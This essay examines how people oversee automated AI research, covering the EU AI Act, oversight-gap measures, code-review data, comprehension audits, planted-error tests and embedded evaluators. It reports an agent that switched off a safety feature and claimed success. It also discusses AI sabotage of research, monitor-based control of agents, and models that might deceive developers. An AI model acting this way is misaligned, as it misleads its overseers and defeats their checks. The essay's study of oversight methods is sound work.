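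A regulator might reply that nobody is "effectively" overseeing the system in that case. That is probably the best reading of the article, since it describes the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks, but the argument would still rest on one adverb. The Act is much clearer about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and a signature without any checking would not be verification. So the drafters could require checking explicitly when they wanted to, and they did so for a narrow class of decisions in which a mistake could send the police after the wrong person.

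None of this would normally apply to the laboratory with 400 findings a week. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they go on the market or into service. Article 14 is useful here mainly as a possible model for a future rule.

### Control comes before, oversight after

Manheim and Homewood think that much of the confusion comes from treating control and oversight as the same thing. They reviewed definitions from management, engineering and earlier work on AI, and proposed a distinction based largely on timing. Control consists of operational measures that people set up before a system runs, or use while it runs, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or is part of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs damage or gives people a reason to avoid the next failure. Oversight can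 also prevent a failure, but only by triggering a control, such as a switch that a supervisor uses after seeing a warning light.

Anthropic's monitoring fits this division well. Mint reports that every action by the company's agents passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Software therefore exercises this control. For oversight, a second system examines what agents have already done and passes about 50 cases a week to people. People also exercise control in advance, because they chose and built the monitors. But as far as these figures go, software controls the agents in the daily running of the research, and people oversee them. A company in this position could honestly say that its agents were under control and that humans had oversight of them,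 but the term "human control" would combine these two separate claims.

The division is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood count testing a system before release as oversight, although it comes before the event. They also describe a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Without changing anything in the factory, managers can treat the inspector either as separate oversight of the line's products or as part of a single system that includes human control.

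A laboratory could take advantage of this by calling the same reviewer a control in one document and oversight in another. To prevent this, the authors propose that developers record, for each method of supervision, when it operates, which risk it addresses, what the human does, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. They argue that stating that there is a human in the loop proves nothing, and that in some systems the human is there to tick a box, providing a "veneer" of oversight for an automated process. If a reviewer had 12 minutes per finding, an honest record would have to list among the method's failures that she misses most flaws.

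They also distinguish two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. If she is tired or careless, a second reviewer can help. If she doesn't understand the work well enough to recognise that type of error, adding reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge won't help. Requiring more people to sign off on a finding therefore addresses only the first problem, and automated research seems likely to produce plenty of the second. Their example is AI-written changes to complex software. In their view, watching such changes as they happen isn't meaningful oversight, because often even the software's developers don't understand what the changes will affect.

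### Oversight that a laboratory could do but doesn't

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs the actor wants. The paper separates three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the demand and the oversight people achieve.

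That subtraction leaves out the capacity for oversight. Chan and colleagues stress that having this capacity doesn't guarantee oversight, because an organisation may leave it unused to save money or out of negligence.

Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether to train its next model with a method that, according to its agents, reduces sycophancy. A sound decision would take people who know the field 20 hours: five to read the code and logs, ten to repeat the main experiment on new data and five to work out why the method succeeds. Three qualified researchers each have eight hours free, but the training run is behind schedule and their manager asks them to help with it instead. One of them spends two hours on the agents' summary and approves the method.

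The demand was 20 hours, the capacity was 24 and the oversight achieved was 2. The gap is therefore 18 hours, although a report on capacity alone would show four hours to spare. Hiring a fourth researcher would raise the capacity to 32 hours but leave the gap unchanged, because the manager would assign the new researcher to the training run. If the agents' next method were so complicated that checking it took 40 hours, the original three researchers would leave a gap of at least 16 hours even if they did nothing else, and hiring would help.

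Hours are a crude unit, since a person can read logs for a week without understanding them. The figure of 20 is a more serious difficulty, because the manager could say that the decision needed only two hours, and if he were right there would be no gap. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for oversight. That is reasonable for studying a trend, but a rule would need the absolute level, and people who disagree about what makes control "meaningful" would disagree about that too. Chan and colleagues also propose looking back at the errors that past reviews missed, which would at least give both sides some evidence.

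They expect automation to narrow the gap in some ways and widen it in others. Agents' work is easier to audit than a human researcher's because agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents constantly, which people would not tolerate. Automation could also give researchers more time for checking, though the company may prefer them to spend it on making models more capable. But agents also produce far more work to review, and people who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

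There is some evidence that demand for human review has already caught up with capacity in coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint on the company's work. This is worrying because a bottleneck creates pressure to review faster. It is also mildly reassuring, because review would not slow the work if reviewers approved everything without reading it.

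Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one of its three measurements as "our ability to oversee and intervene" in what the company's agents do. Taken literally, that phrase describes a capacity, but the figures are better than the label because they count actions that the monitors examined and cases that went to people. They don't cover what those people concluded or whether anything changed as a result.

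### Whether the existing words are any clearer

Critics call "meaningful human control" underspecified, but so are most of the existing terms. Two readers who knew everything about the sycophancy decision could still disagree about whether the researcher who spent two hours on a summary had supervised the work. She clearly gave her approval, but "approval" is more definite only because it requires so little.

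"Oversight" may be the least clear of these terms, because specialists define it in conflicting ways. A laboratory that carefully studies a finding a month after adopting it, and does nothing further, has exercised oversight as Manheim and Homewood define it but not as Chan and colleagues do, because their definition requires control as well as understanding. A law that required "effective human oversight" of automated research could be read either way. Anyone who rejects "meaningful human control" as underspecified therefore can't defend the current terms as a clear alternative.

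Researchers agree more about understanding. Clymer and colleagues make it their first recommendation, Chan and colleagues include it in their definition, and Manheim and Homewood treat it as a condition for meaningful oversight. Understanding is also easier to test than supervision or control, because an examiner can ask the reviewer to explain the result.

### What review after the fact can deliver

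"Control" has one advantage over "oversight" in that it suggests a person can still change what happens. For the same reason, it is the wrong word for much of what people do in automated research. Manheim and Homewood give good reasons to review decisions afterwards. Managers who expect a review have more reason to be careful, the organisation can avoid repeating a mistake, and other companies can learn from it. But a review can correct a failure only if the reviewer can detect it and someone can undo it. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the payment. A laboratory can easily withdraw a flawed finding before training a model on it, but withdrawing it afterwards is very expensive. If the model has meanwhile written code and run experiments for its successors, the laboratory may be unable to trace everything the flaw affected.

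Whether a review counts as control depends on which step it comes before. Reviewing a finished experiment is too late to control the experiment itself, but it can control the decision to use the result. The rule that halted the whole batch of 400 findings was a control because the laboratory had not yet adopted any of them. The same check a month later would have been oversight, however carefully the reviewers did it.

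In 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was far from nominal by the criteria of understanding and independence, because METR had seen extensive private data and reached a conclusion that the company may not have welcomed.

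However, outsiders cannot fully check that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to speed up.

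Even an unredacted review would have come too late to affect any decision Anthropic made in July. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. Anthropic can still consider the finding when it next decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

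## How to measure whether reviewers change what automated research produces

A laboratory can count approvals, review hours and comments from its ordinary records, but these counts don't show how often a reviewer kept a flawed result out of a model. Most of the published evidence concerns code, which is easier to study than research findings because software companies record every change and every review. This evidence is relevant because agents run their experiments by writing code, but code that runs perfectly can still test the wrong thing.

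### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company was labelling around 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

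Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

People commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total had tripled. The number without any human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed at all rose about ninefold.

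The usual measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before and 85% at the end, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

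Flat merge and reversal rates are weak evidence because both depend on people noticing faults. If reviewers approve everything, the merge rate stays high however bad the code is. An engineer reverses a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding not to write a fix instead. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 30 of them faulty, and its engineers notice and reverse 10. The next year it merges 3,000, 135 of them faulty, and they notice and reverse 30. The reversal rate is 1% in both years, but unnoticed faults rise from 20 to 105.

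The rate would also be flat if the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, or if human comments had seldom prevented faults. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to assign human review to some changes at random, or know from another source which changes were faulty.

The study also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have paid them more attention, though it is unclear how much of that attention led to corrections.

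Research on public code is just as mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five coding agents with human programmers. Pull requests from four of the five received more comments than those from humans, yet people merged the work of all five faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests co-written by a human and an AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

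### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) is closer to the subject because it studies code from AI projects. It compares the public repositories of 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the same repositories in the nine months to June 2026. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, they wrote 1.8 on changes with no trace of AI and 1.4 on changes with a trace. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the changes without one must include some AI-written code.

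Much of this fall of more than half comes from measuring comments per line. The changes had become far longer, and the line counts include generated files and copied libraries that few people would comment on. The paper's figures imply that comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. But a longer change should attract more comments if people read it with the same care, so the true loss of attention probably lies between the two figures.

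The share of changes that people reviewed at all was more stable. It stayed near 80% for changes with no trace of AI and was typically about eight points lower for changes with one. The exception was 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026, although the fall was much smaller in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume and did not check whether AI wrote their code.

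Even an attentive reviewer has to understand the work. The same paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills. The experiments involved learners, so a researcher reviewing work in a familiar field might lose less, but people in AI laboratories report something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

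### Two cases in which people made a difference

Other evidence suggests that people still affect what agents produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. According to eWeek, it found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If those interventions were necessary, the agents would have failed at most of these tasks on their own.

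But an intervention could mean correcting a flawed experiment or merely restarting a crashed job. Much of the agents' work was coding, troubleshooting and watching over training runs, so many interventions may have been restarts or similar routine fixes. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest published proxy for human understanding, but they note that it doesn't separate people who understood the code from people who reacted when something failed. A falling rate could mean either that agents needed less help or that people had stopped looking. OpenAI's charts of successful tasks also leave out uncertain outcomes, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, and a reviewer's judgement would matter most in those cases.

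The best evidence on research findings comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers rejected both results. A reviewer who only checked that the code ran would probably have accepted them.

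These graders had already worked through the same question, an advantage most reviewers lack, and they may have preferred their own approach. Their two rejections also don't show that they would have accepted a good result, since a grader who rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. But a laboratory could use the method to test its ordinary reviewers by giving them the agents' reports without the original papers and checking whether they reach the same verdict as the experts.

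### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking reviewers' understanding directly through a comprehension audit, an approach that is still untested. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would have to explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, and the work could not go ahead if they failed.

The auditors are technical experts, ideally from outside the company, who work inside it for months. They audit "contributions", which are units of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusion. One contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. They study the code, logs and results before they notify the team, which then has little time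 to prepare.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. The team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. The auditors want to know what the team members understood when they approved the work, so they must say if they learned something after that.

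The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important question, at least one person present must have an adequate answer, but different people can answer different questions. This is looser than the tracing condition, which a single person has to meet. However, auditors who question two engineers together have a good chance of finding what neither knows.

After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. If failures repeat, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. A team's work also goes on hold if the team fails to meet the auditors in time. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty, because the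 proposal is meant to keep people honest without making scapegoats of them.

The paper includes an invented example, drafted by Claude, of a team whose software runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, and the leader replies that the software would leave it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that stopped early could beat runs that finished. Nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although an inspector with only the review records would have found nothing wrong, because colleagues had reviewed every change and review times were normal.

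### How many audits a laboratory needs

Auditors can detect a general loss of understanding even though they can examine only a small share of a laboratory's work. A short calculation shows how many audits this takes.

Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit, and *p* the chance the auditors want of finding at least one failure. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the audits are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The auditors need this to be no more than 1 − *p*:

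(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − f) ≤ ln(1 − p). Dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

With *f* at 25% and *p* at 99%, the right-hand side is 4.605 / 0.2877, or about 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure. The first three rows of this table match theirs, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer problem.

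| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would be a modest burden for a large laboratory. If a quarter of its work were beyond its own staff, the audits would almost certainly reveal the problem. They would probably miss a rare one. If 1% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would have about a 16% chance of finding one. A clean record would also provide limited reassurance, because if 5% of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would pass about 42% of the time.

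A rare failure could be the one that matters, for instance if the laboratory is about to train its main model using the only method that nobody understands. This is a good reason to choose some contributions for their importance or for warning signs, as the proposal does, but the formula applies only to those the auditors choose at random.

It also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only 60%, they will find a true failure rate of 25% to be about 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. Choosing several contributions from the same team can also weaken the sample. Suppose a quarter of the teams have lost track of all their work and the rest understand theirs. Sixteen audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if each covers a different randomly chosen team, but only a 68% chance if they are split evenly among four teams, because the last three audits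 in each team repeat the result of the first.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours for each meeting, and 150 hours of staff time. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

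If the pilot found no gaps in anyone's knowledge, either the staff understood their work well or the audit was too easy. The paper acknowledges that the pilot's results do not show which. The laboratory could test this by having engineers who had no part in a contribution study it for a day and then take the audit. If they passed, the audit would be measuring preparation more than how well the approver understood the work when approving it.

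### What a pass does not show

Understanding a result does not make it correct. In a second invented example from the paper, a benchmark score shifts by six points in one run. The engineer repeats the test with a different random seed on another machine, gets a normal-looking score and reports only that one. When the auditors ask about this, the engineer admits that they don't know what caused the shift and can't justify leaving out the first run. The team passes because the engineer understands the weakness in the analysis once the auditors point it out.

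Bodkin and colleagues intend this outcome. They want to separate a loss of understanding from the errors of scientific judgement that every laboratory makes, and to avoid giving people a reason to hide mistakes. The auditors would recommend more rigour. This approach is sensible for an audit of understanding, but the reported score may still be wrong, and the grade doesn't stop the laboratory from relying on it. If the benchmark measured deception, the laboratory might pass the audit and then train a deceptive model.

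The grading rules make this more likely. They require deep understanding of a contribution's design, code and process, but only good familiarity with its findings and the analysis behind them. Those priorities suit software, but a laboratory deciding whether to believe an alignment result would probably want to reverse them.

The rules also depend on words such as "adequate" and "important", which again leave open how much is enough. Lin and colleagues (2026), whose work the proposal builds on, address this with a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which Bodkin and colleagues describe as a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. Lin and colleagues would test people periodically without AI and have institutions take corrective action when someone falls short.

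A threshold like this would give "meaningful" a definite limit, but there may not be one, because understanding probably declines gradually and a person may know the code well and the statistics badly. Someone would then have to pick the limit. A laboratory could base the choice on evidence by comparing reviewers' scores on comprehension tests with the share of known errors they catch. If reviewers who scored below 60% caught almost no errors and those who scored above it caught most of them, 60% would be a defensible limit. If the catch rate rose smoothly with the score, the laboratory would have to decide how many missed errors it could accept.

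### Learning from errors that got through

A laboratory can also study the errors it discovers after adopting a result. Chan and colleagues, who defined the oversight gap, call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. The laboratory would record how serious each error was, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the work had received.

A laboratory needs to compare the review times of flawed findings with those of all its findings. Suppose it discovers twelve seriously flawed findings in a year, and reviewers had spent less than fifteen minutes on ten of them. If 85% of *all* findings got less than fifteen minutes, ten out of twelve is about what one would expect even if the length of a review made no difference. The laboratory would also need to allow for the importance of each finding. People spend longer reviewing important findings and later look harder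 for flaws in them, which could make careful review appear to produce more flaws than careless review.

The great advantage of a retrospective is that the errors are real, but the results are late and incomplete. By the time a defect appears, the laboratory may have trained a model on it, and the figures omit defects that nobody discovers. Chan and colleagues also rate this the most laborious of the measures they suggest for tracking how automation affects oversight.

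An old statistical method estimates how many errors remain undiscovered by having two groups search the same set of adopted findings separately. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The groups found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the groups miss different errors. The estimate leaves out any kind of error that neither group understands, so it is too low for the most dangerous errors.

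### Planting known errors

A laboratory can find out what its reviewers would stop by giving them work with known flaws. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage, and the mammography experiment did something similar with wrong suggestions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for people who review automated research. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda posted online, comes closest. It proposes inserting flaws into clean records of agents' work and using the altered records in user studies, but it has no results yet.

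Staff copy a finding they have reproduced and introduce a mistake that a researcher could make in good faith. They might let test data leak into the training data, compare the new method with an unfairly weak one, or claim that a result holds generally when it holds on only one of ten benchmarks. They put the altered finding in the normal queue, follow it until someone decides whether to adopt it, and then withdraw it. They also follow some unaltered findings to see how often reviewers reject good work.

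The result can be a single number, the share of sound findings that the laboratory adopts minus the share of flawed ones. Reviewers who approve everything score zero, because the laboratory adopts 100% of both. Reviewers who reject 10% of findings at random also score zero, because it adopts 90% of both, although the entropy formula would have given them the maximum score. The invented laboratory where reviewers had 12 minutes per finding adopted 99% of sound findings and 85% of flawed ones, for a score of 14 points. The second laboratory, whose reviewers caught 75% of flaws, scores 74.

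The test runs until the decision to adopt, so it also detects a manager who overrules good rejections, which a comprehension audit could miss. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted errors but the manager approved 20 of those 30 anyway, the laboratory would have stopped only 10.

Forty planted errors would be enough to tell the two laboratories apart. If reviewers catch six of them, their true detection rate is probably between 7% and 29%, and if they catch thirty, it is probably between 60% and 86%. A laboratory could also vary the conditions, for instance by randomly giving some reviewers 12 minutes and others two hours, to measure how much the extra time helps. The study of the software company lacked this kind of experimental comparison.

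Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether its oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the exercise as described mainly tests automated monitors, not people. It also tests for sabotage rather than honest mistakes, which can occur anywhere. A saboteur puts a flaw where reviewers are least likely to look, so reviewers who catch most honest mistakes might still miss sabotage.

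Planted errors have limits too. Their designers can plant only the mistakes they think of, and *Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that the ambiguous or obscured mistakes of a subtly incompetent agent are much harder to detect than obvious ones. Reviewers may also be more careful if they know they are being tested. Bodkin's team cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A permanent programme of tests would help keep reviewers careful, but a single month of testing would lead the laboratory to overestimate them.

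A planted finding could also contaminate the research. If it appeared on a shared forum like the one in the August study, it could shape dozens of experiments before anyone withdrew it, so staff would have to keep the agents from accessing it.

The test must also use the material that reviewers normally see. A person can read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes. If the agents' output doubles and the number of reviewers does not, each finding gets 1,500 words, and the summary has to leave out more of what the agents did. Even an attentive reviewer can't catch an error that appears only in the part left out.

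*Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes an error that its author almost missed. He asked an agent to find a way to subvert a safety feature, and it reported success. He told it to refine the attack, but a few exchanges later he became suspicious, searched back through the long output, and found that the agent had simply switched the feature off. A reviewer who saw only the report of success would have had no reason to doubt it. A laboratory could measure this problem by planting some errors in the summary and others only in the logs, then comparing how many of each its reviewers catch.

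### Research that only argument can check

Someone has to know that a planted error is an error, which is easy when the mistake is leaked data and much harder when it is a bad argument. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a physics textbook is reliable, a person can check its equations or ask who wrote it and how. Most evaluation does some of each, and people rely more on the process when they are less able to check the output.

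In his account, the output is easiest to check when success means raising a number, such as a benchmark score. Other empirical work is harder to judge because people have to interpret the experiments. Conceptual alignment research is the hardest because people can judge it only by argument. It covers questions such as how a more capable model might deceive its developers, or whether a training method that works now will keep working on models nobody has built yet.

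All the tests work less well on conceptual research. To plant an error in an argument, the test designers need one that experts agree is an error. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, and the flaws they would all recognise, such as a plain contradiction, are the easiest to catch, so a high catch rate on those would mean little. A retrospective has to wait until the defect becomes apparent, which might happen only when a model misbehaves in the way the research was supposed to prevent. A comprehension audit would still show whether someone could explain the argument, but people can understand an argument and still disagree about whether it is sound, as philosophers often do.

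Open-ended work is also vulnerable because agents follow many branches at once. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* notes that one missed error can invalidate all the work that depends on it. If the error is in the reasoning behind the first branch, the later experiments may all be run correctly and still answer the wrong question.

When people can't judge the output, they can try to judge the process. With a human colleague, this often means having good evidence that she is honestly trying to do good research. Carlsmith thinks such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. Developers can study a system's internal workings and its behavior on work they can check, then try to predict how it will behave on work they can't. A system that was deliberately misleading them could make this evidence unreliable. A similar problem arises with reviewers even without deception, because catching a high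 share of flaws in experiments doesn't show that they can spot a bad argument.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks the research needed to build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher is mostly empirical, and that such research could then be used to test better ways of checking conceptual work. Some questions that were once purely conceptual have also become testable as models have improved.

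But he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual even when all its evidence comes from experiments, because someone has to judge whether the experiments together justify the conclusion. A laboratory might have a method that reduces deception on every benchmark, and reviewers who catch three-quarters of planted errors in experiments like these. It would still have to decide whether the method will work on its next, more capable model, and it would not have measured how often reviewers catch errors in that kind of decision.

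## Arguments for and against adopting the phrase

A laboratory can use planted errors and comprehension audits to measure how well its reviewers work, whether or not it also promises "meaningful human control". Nobody appears to have argued for or against making that promise for automated alignment research, but writers on weapons, data protection and AI companies have supplied most of the premises such arguments would need.

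### The case for adoption

A supporter could argue as follows:

1. The wording that laboratories use now permits nominal review.
2. The word "meaningful" makes anyone who claims control show more than a signature.
3. The phrase comes with conditions that scholars have already worked out.
4. Adopting it would therefore make the requirements for automated alignment research sharper.

The claim about current wording rests on public texts. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of Claude "leading" a task includes a human who approves the output but doesn't require that person to understand it. They find the same gap in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because its auditors check whether a company has management processes, not what its staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. Stricter wording exists,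 such as Clymer and colleagues' recommendation that developers thoroughly understand safety-critical details, but no laboratory has to follow it.

Data-protection law offers the best evidence that the word "meaningful" can exclude a bare signature. European law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and gives people extra rights against them, such as the right to contest the result. An obvious way for companies to avoid these rules was to have an employee sign each decision, so regulators stated in their guidance that human oversight counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied the law to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little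 more than symbolic.

Uber lost a court case because its human review was only nominal. But the drivers knew they had lost their work and could sue, whereas nobody outside a laboratory is told when a reviewer approves a flawed finding. Regulators had also defined "meaningful" in terms of the reviewer's authority and competence, so the case did not depend on the word alone.

Some researchers already read "meaningful" strictly. The Beijing statement on red lines requires only explicit human approval and assistance before an AI system improves itself. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is "meaningless", and that "meaningful adherence" to the statement therefore requires people to understand what they approve. Supporters of the phrase hope everyone would read the word this way, but a laboratory's lawyers could interpret it differently.

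The phrase comes with substantive conditions, but they are inconsistent. Holland Michel notes that for some people meaningful control means a hand directly on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who coded part of the targeting during development. A laboratory could choose between versions that differ just as much. Amoroso and Tamburrini's test rules out a reviewer who signs everything, but a laboratory could meet the tracking and tracing conditions while she continues to do so. Adopting the phrase doesn't determine which version applies, and a laboratory with a deadline has a reason to choose the loosest. The requirements become more precise only if whoever adopts the phrase also writes down which conditions it stands for.

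### The case against adoption

An opponent could reply that good conditions slow research, so competing laboratories will keep the phrase and drop the conditions. Readers will still take the phrase as evidence of safety, and laboratories will relax their other checks because they have this one. The research would then be less safe than if nobody had adopted the phrase.

How much the conditions slow research depends on which ones a laboratory picks. In the hypothetical laboratory with 400 findings a week, spending two hours on every finding would take 800 hours, or twenty full-time reviewers instead of two. If the two reviewers study a random 40 and can halt the batch, the hours of review don't increase, though the halts delay sound findings.

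A delay also holds back more progress as research speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. A four-week halt before a release would now lose the company as much progress as it used to make in more than seven weeks. But missing a flaw also takes time if the company has to retrain a model to remove it. The opponent is right that conditions cause delay, but a laboratory that counts only that delay will overstate how much time the conditions take overall.

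### What happened to a promise of access

Recent events offer a rough test of the prediction that laboratories will keep a phrase and drop its conditions. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company to assess its safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

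Anthropic's first arrangement comes fairly close to that description. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

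Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot with a handful of models, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more, but Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refuses.

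Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. According to NPR, OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

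One company has therefore roughly kept to the words, and the other has so far delivered much less. Two programmes, both only a few months old, are thin support for a prediction about laboratories in general. The episode also gives some support to the case for public promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the access as "deep" and linking the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Critics still compared the access with "employee-like". Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already made the commitment.

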